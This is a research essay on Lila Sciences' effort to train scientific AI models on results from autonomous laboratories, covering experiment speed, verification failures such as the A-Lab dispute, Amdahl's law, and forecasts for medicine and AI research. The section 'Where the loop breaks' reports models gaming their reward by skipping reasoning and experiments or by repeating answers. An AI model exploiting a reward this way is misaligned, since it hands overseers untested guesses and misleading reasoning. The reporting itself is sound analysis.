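| One field | the same number of measurements, all from the field of the test | whether breadth helps |
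| Notebook | none, but the model can look up all of Lila's results | whether the model must train on the data or only have access to it |

Every version would get the same tools, computing and number of experiments on new problems, and the scientists judging the results would not know which version had proposed what. Comparing the versions with an ordinary optimization program under the same limits would show how much of the success came from search alone. The "notebook" and "no new experiments" versions matter most for Lila's claim, because if either did as well as the full version, a rival could do as well without training on new experiments.

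Lila does not appear to have published such a comparison, but other researchers have tested parts of it. The closest to the test of breadth is *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), which trained a small model in simulated laboratories. In one type of task, the model had to decide whether a claimed effect was real, using a laboratory's data and a budget for new experiments. A model trained only on this type of task improved its success rate from 58% to 72% between the eighth and sixteenth rounds, but it did not improve on a second type, comparing methods, where it scored 17% and then 13%. A model trained on both types reached 33% on the second but only 58% on the first.

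So the skill did not carry over by itself, even though both tasks involved judging evidence. This supports Lila's decision to train on many fields, but not Beam's expectation that breadth will reduce the data each field needs. When the two models had practiced a similar number of tasks of the first type, the broader one was slightly ahead in one comparison and slightly behind in another. The study used a small model and only one training run for each version, so its results are far from decisive about Lila's models.

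Some of the benefit may also be possible without training. *LabEvolver* (2026) describes an agent that operates real laboratory equipment and improves by storing lessons from experience, without changing the model's parameters. The agent still relies on skills and safety rules that people wrote, and may struggle with operations it has not seen. In chemistry, some useful training needs no new laboratory work. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) reports an early experiment in which a model at first could not plan how to make any of the molecules it was given, but got some right after reinforcement learning alone. NVIDIA's open training software now includes an environment based on that work, according to Huerta and colleagues.

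*The Little Scientist* (2026) shows how easily a result can be wrongly credited to a loop of hypotheses and tests. Its system proposed hypotheses, tested them and used the failures to guide its search for a better algorithm for finding patterns in DNA. About 17 of 64 attempts brought an improvement, and the final algorithm beat an established one. But the same model did just as well when the researchers asked it for one-off answers, with no hypotheses and no memory of earlier attempts. Learning from failure may matter more when experiments are expensive than in a software search, where each attempt costs little. Lila's account of its catalyst work still needs the same comparison with a model working without hypotheses or memory of earlier attempts.

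### Where the loop breaks

Reinforcement learning encourages whatever earns the reward, which may not be what the designers intended. Beam said that Lila's model sometimes answers without reasoning or running an experiment. Lila can score such an answer if it already has the result on record, and in some cases the shortcut is "not a bad strategy". A model that has learned enough to predict the result should save the robot's time. But on a new problem, the same behavior would give Lila a confident but untested guess.

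At other times, the model's reasoning collapses into repeating the final answer over and over, which sometimes earns a higher reward. Beam doesn't know why. He also warned that a model's written reasoning is often a poor guide to how it reached its answer.

In what Lila calls "experimentally verified" reasoning, the experiment checks the conclusion, not the steps that led to it. If a model proposes a good catalyst for a bad reason, training on the result reinforces the bad reason too. Over many varied problems, bad reasons should lead to wrong answers more often than good ones do, so training may gradually remove them. Mathematics allows a stricter check, because a proof checker can test every line.

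The measurement can also be wrong, or the software may misread it. In 2023, the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, reported making dozens of new inorganic materials in 17 days. Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *LAP*, put the count at 36 of 57 targets. In a 2024 critique, the chemists Leslie Schoop, Robert Palgrave and colleagues examined the products and concluded that none was new. They argued that the A-Lab's automated analysis of X-ray patterns was unreliable. They also said that the predictions behind the targets had assigned each element its own place in the crystal, although elements often share places, and that the A-Lab had therefore misidentified many known compounds as new.

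Such a mistake adds a false claim to the literature, and in a training loop it would also teach the model to make similar mistakes. Gómez-Bombarelli said that the A-Lab paper was a turning point, after which other scientists began to hold AI to their usual standards, and that Lila has to meet those standards. Lila records conditions such as humidity, which may explain an odd result, and can quickly repeat an experiment. Repetition catches accidents, but if the analysis software misreads a pattern once, it will probably misread it the same way again. To catch such errors, Lila needs a different instrument or an independent expert. Zhu and colleagues propose that every automated result should carry its units, calibration and uncertainty, which would at least let a model give less weight to doubtful measurements.

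Even an accurate measurement may reward a model for the wrong thing. According to Newsroom America, many materials pass a laboratory test but then wear out quickly, cost too much or prove impossible to make in quantity, so Amazon's agreement with Lila counts a material as a discovery only when it works in real use. A coolant, for instance, must stay stable at the scale of a full data center. Lila tries to allow for this by having the model consider manufacturing costs from the first experiment, but those costs are estimates that the laboratory cannot quickly check.

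### Choosing the question

All of this training teaches a model to answer questions that somebody has already asked, and Beam agrees that this is not enough for scientific superintelligence. Lila Sciences' *What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026) describes Stanley's team of nine, whose job is to find new questions.

Stanley's approach goes back to Picbreeder, a website he and his students built in 2007. Visitors chose a picture they liked, and the program produced mutated versions for them to choose from. Stanley once picked what looked like an alien's face, and some generations later it had become a racing car. If he had set out to make a car, he would have had no reason to choose the face. He concluded that a search aimed directly at a goal may discard the steps that lead to it.

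His team therefore works with "quality-diversity" algorithms, which keep the best example of each of many kinds instead of a single winner. One member compares this to listing the best restaurant in every neighborhood at every price, whereas an ordinary program would list only the highest-rated one. Others are writing software that tracks the ideas a language model has already produced and prompts it for different ones. The team is applying its methods to mRNA and to quantum dots, tiny crystals used in electronics.

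This work does not fit easily into the rest of Lila's method. An instrument can measure how long an mRNA molecule lasts, but not whether its stability was an interesting thing to study. The team is still working on how to judge which ideas are interesting, among other problems, and it is not clear that more experiments will solve this one. Thomas Sheppard, who links the team with Lila's laboratory scientists, thinks that transformative creativity probably needs another breakthrough.

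A person still chose the question in Lila's best-documented project, its work on CAR-T therapy. The project began when von Maltzahn asked his scientists over a holiday weekend whether their unusually stable mRNA might improve the therapy.

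## How much faster experiments can make science

If models have to learn from experiments, the time an experiment takes limits how fast they can learn. Escalante Bio, which writes protein design software, made this point in a post titled "Your Experiment Has a Runtime", which the reading list *Protein & Binder Design* summarizes as "wall-clock time matters". When the hosts of Latent Space asked Beam about this, he conceded that biology sets a minimum time for experiments, because nobody can speed up the ribosome, the part of a cell that builds proteins.

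Lila's own mRNA work has such a minimum, because a laboratory has to wait 15 days to find out whether a design still produces protein on day 15. It can test thousands of designs in that time, but it can run only 24 consecutive rounds a year. If the amount of protein on day 2 reliably predicted the amount on day 15, it could run about 180. But establishing that the prediction is reliable would take many 15-day experiments.

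### Shortening the wait

Lila has found a shortcut of this kind for porous materials. Chemists usually measure how much gas such a material takes up by letting gas into a sealed box, waiting, and calculating the amount from the fall in pressure. Then they raise the pressure and wait again. Gómez-Bombarelli said this takes about a day per sample and is hard to do in parallel, because each extra sample needs another gas line. His team built an instrument that measures a different property, from which they can infer the result of the pressure method. It handles 96 materials in about an hour, or 2,304 in a day instead of one. Lila puts the gain at about 2,500-fold.

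Most of that gain comes from testing materials side by side. The wait for any one result fell only from a day to an hour. A model that learns in rounds must have the results of one round before it can plan the next, so a ten-round search would spend about a 24th as long on measurement. The new test is also indirect, and it is most likely to be wrong about materials unlike the ones Lila used to check it. A search for new materials will turn up many of those, so Lila would still need the slow test for its best candidates.

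Lila prefers quick repeated rounds to one large, noisy screen. Suppose it can run 1,000 tests. A single screen commits all of them before any results come in, while ten rounds of 100 let the model use earlier results to choose the last 900. But ten rounds mean ten waits instead of one, which add up to ten days if a round takes a day and ten months if it takes a month. The preference therefore makes most sense where experiments are already fast. Beam makes an exception for subjects the model knows almost nothing about, where starting with a big, slow batch of data may be better. Latent Space also discussed pooled tests, which put anywhere from a thousand to a billion variants on one plate and pick out the winners, often by reading DNA tags. These test many variants quickly, but only work for things that can carry a tag.

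Speed may also change what scientists try. Asimov Press' *The Magic of Fast Feedback Loops* quotes the programmer James Somers on how people search Google more because searching takes them no time. A chemist whose test takes an hour might likewise try ideas that would not have seemed worth a day-long test.

### The work that people still do

People at Lila take the caps off test tubes, because this is easy for a person and hard for a robot. They also carry samples to instruments that the laboratory's magnetic transport track does not reach. The model issues the same kind of instruction whether a robot or a person carries it out. Beam said Lila will spend money on a robot only where that makes sense, and is not trying to automate as much as possible.

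This is sensible, but a short manual step can cause a long delay. If a plate needs uncapping at midnight and nobody arrives until eight, the experiment is delayed by eight hours. Lila has not published how much of its running time is lost to such delays.

The A-Lab in Berkeley now runs its cycles roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher, according to *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7* (Sisson, 2026). The robots cannot always recover when a rack jams or a powder runs out at night, so a graduate student gets an alert and tries to fix the problem from bed. People also choose what to study and check the results, and checking can take far longer than the experiments. The A-Lab made its disputed materials in 17 days in 2023, and the correction to the paper came more than two years later.

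Switching from one kind of experiment to another takes even more labor. *Self-Building Labs* (Bai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) argues that automated laboratories can run only the procedures their builders planned for, and that adapting them takes extensive engineering by specialists. The paper's own system does much of that engineering itself. It builds a simulated copy of the laboratory from photographs, practices there, and then refines its movements on the real robots. In one demonstration, a person supplied the starting information and approved the plan, and the system prepared a plate to compare 48 recipes for quantum dots. Better software can remove weeks of setup, but the plate still had to sit at 60 °C for eight hours while the crystals grew.

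Beam hopes for a similar time saving. He said that adding an instrument to Lila's platform now takes about 30 days and that he would like it to take 30 minutes within two years, though he said Lila might not manage it.

### Clinical trials and scale-up

Lila expects its customers to run clinical trials and build pilot plants, rather than doing so itself. For many discoveries, most of the waiting comes after customers take over.

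Beam said between 5% and 8% of drugs that enter human trials are approved. *Clinical Development Success Rates and Contributing Factors 2011–2020* (2021), by the trade group BIO and its partners, reports a rate of 7.9% and an average of 10.5 years from the first trial to approval. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2019) reports 13.8%, using a different method and an earlier period. So Beam's range is reasonable but on the low side.

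In BIO's data, only 29% of drugs got through the second phase of trials, the lowest success rate of any stage. This phase is usually the first serious test of whether a drug works in patients, and nearly all the drugs that entered it had looked good in cells and animals. A faster laboratory running the same cell and animal tests would send more drugs into trials, but not necessarily better ones.

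Materials face a comparable stage when someone has to make them in quantity. Gómez-Bombarelli said Lila has used the same recipe for quantum dots at volumes from a few milliliters to almost a liter. This is a good sign, but factory production is a much larger step.

Amazon's agreement with Lila, announced in December 2026 and worth up to $100 million, is meant to include this stage from the beginning, since a material has to work in real use to count as a discovery. Newsroom America reported that the first projects concern cooling for data centers, lower-carbon fuels for aircraft and heavy transport, heat-sealable coatings for packaging, and the tiny flaws in materials that cause errors in quantum computers. An Amazon manager said that all discoveries and intellectual property from the program will belong to Amazon, according to CFi.CN's *亚马逊1亿重注AI材料实验室 剑指低碳量子突破* (2026). Whether Lila may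 train its models on the measurements is a separate question that matters more to Lila's argument.

Amazon's standard is a better verifier than a laboratory test, but a much slower one. A week of testing can't directly show that a coolant will last ten years, so engineers heat materials to age them faster. By a common rule of thumb, chemical reactions double in speed with every 10 °C rise in temperature, so a material kept 40 °C above its normal temperature would go through a year of aging in about 23 days. The rule fails if the heat causes damage that would never occur in normal use. Zitnik similarly says that AI agents in biomedicine will have to learn from feedback that is sparse, delayed and noisy. The results that matter most to patients and manufacturers tend to come last, and there are few of them to train on.

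### What the slowest stage does to the total

Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, describes how much a whole job gains when some of its parts speed up. If a part takes up a fraction *f* of the original time and becomes *s* times as fast, it then takes *f*/*s*. For a project with three stages:

speed-up = 1 / (f₁/s₁ + f₂/s₂ + f₃/s₃)

Take a ten-year project that is 40% thinking, 30% laboratory work and 30% trials. These shares are invented, and real projects vary widely.

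| Change | Thinking (years) | Laboratory (years) | Trials (years) | Total (years) | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Thinking 100 times faster | 0.04 | 3 | 3 | 6.04 | 1.7 |
| Laboratory work 10 times faster as well | 0.04 | 0.3 | 3 | 3.34 | 3.0 |
| Thinking and laboratory work take no time | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3.3 |

Making the laboratory ten times faster cuts the total from 6.04 years to 3.34, a 1.8-fold gain. Without the faster thinking, it would cut the total only from 10 years to 7.3, a gain of less than 1.4-fold. So a fast laboratory becomes more valuable as general models get better at the thinking, even if nobody trains a model on its data. This helps Lila's business more than its theory that experimental data limits AI in science. After both improvements, halving the length of the trials would bring another 1.8-fold gain, as much as the tenfold faster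 laboratory did.

Lila's CAR-T project allows a rough calculation with less hypothetical numbers. Beam said a team of this kind can do five years of biotechnology work in six months. If trials and approval still took 10.5 years, BIO's average, the time needed to get a drug to patients would fall from 15.5 years to 11. Making the laboratory stage ten times faster would therefore make the whole process about 1.4 times faster.

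Amdahl's law is about how long one project takes, but a company can get more done without shortening any project. It can run twenty projects at once, if it has the money and can find enough patients. It can also pick better drug candidates. At an approval rate of 8%, a company needs on average 12.5 drugs in trials for each success, and at 16% it needs about six. Doubling the rate is realistic, since Minikel and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, found that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed when human genetics linked their target to the disease. Beam hopes Lila will also improve the odds that a trial succeeds, which he compares to loading a die.

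One of Beam's examples suggests that a trial sometimes needs existing knowledge rather than more experiments. Emily Whitehead, the first child cured of leukemia with CAR-T therapy, nearly died of her reaction to the treatment. She survived because a doctor involved happened to know of an antibody that could calm the reaction, having learned about it through his own daughter's arthritis. Beam tells the story to show the value of broad knowledge, but this knowledge was already in the medical literature, where a model trained on text could have found it.

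### Forecasts for medicine and materials

Amdahl's law implies that when AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck should move to later stages, such as testing and checking. Gamble described growing backlogs of untested hypotheses, which are consistent with this.

A backlog of untested ideas can grow without science slowing down. If a group has ten ideas a month and can test eight, its backlog grows by two a month. If AI doubles its ideas to twenty, the backlog grows by twelve a month, but the group still tests eight. It benefits from the extra ideas only if they help it choose better ones to test.

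In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that powerful AI could compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10, by designing and directing experiments as well as analyzing data. He wrote that progress would still be limited by the speed of the physical world, including cells and animals, and by missing data, systems too complex to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He thought intelligence would make it possible to get around many of these limits over time. A few inventions, such as gene editing and cheap DNA sequencing, have driven much of biology's progress, and he argued that more and better researchers could have made many of them years earlier.

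Amodei's forecast therefore already includes much of what Lila says about experiments. They disagree about how far intelligence can reduce the number and length of experiments. Amodei's figures amount to a tenfold speed-up, which would shorten the hypothetical ten-year project to one year. Thinking and laboratory work would take about four months, leaving eight for the trials, which would have to run about 4.5 times faster than before.

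Amodei argued that trials can be short when a drug works very well, and pointed to the COVID-19 vaccines, which reached the public in about nine months. That was an unusually favorable case. Governments paid in advance, companies overlapped the phases, and the virus spread so fast that the trials soon had enough infections to compare. A trial of a drug to slow Alzheimer's disease takes longer because researchers have to wait for patients to decline.

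Amodei has not withdrawn the forecast. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, says powerful AI could be as little as one or two years away. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the next month, he was more cautious about how soon the benefits would follow, because someone still has to manufacture each new drug and get it through regulation. A forecaster who accepts this should give two dates, one for when AI can do the research and a later one for when patients get the treatment.

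### Research on AI itself

In AI research, an experiment is usually a computation, such as training a model and testing it, so researchers don't have to wait for cells to grow. OpenAI estimates how often its agents complete research tasks without human help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October, and for tasks of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that serves models. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026). By November, some were using up to $23,000,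 according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026).

These figures measure help with tasks, not faster progress. In September, OpenAI reported that researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since the company began counting in January 2025, but that its computing power had also grown a great deal. The company expects the tasks hardest to automate to become the bottlenecks, as Amdahl's law implies.

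Computers are also much easier to reassign than laboratories, which could not turn a furnace for ceramics into an incubator for human cells in a week. In August 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons. In the following week, the computing used by Astra-class models in one set of training workloads fell by 59%, and other models took up about 85% of the freed computing.

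Lila's argument matters much more for forecasts about medicine and materials than for forecasts about AI improving AI. A company could automate most of its AI research without running any chemical reactions, and OpenAI's pretraining loss fell steeply in 2026 without a new kind of laboratory data.

But computing can also be scarce. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* describes interviews in which most AI researchers said the main constraint on faster progress was the time machine-learning experiments take to run. A large training run can take months, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, much as a catalyst that works in the lab may fail in a factory. OpenAI also expects computing to matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

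But a shortage of computing differs from a wait for cells to grow, because more chips let researchers run more experiments at once and finish many of them sooner, and better methods can reduce the computing each experiment needs. Adding chips does take factories, power stations and sometimes new materials, so over several years AI research also depends on the kind of physical work that Lila wants to speed up.
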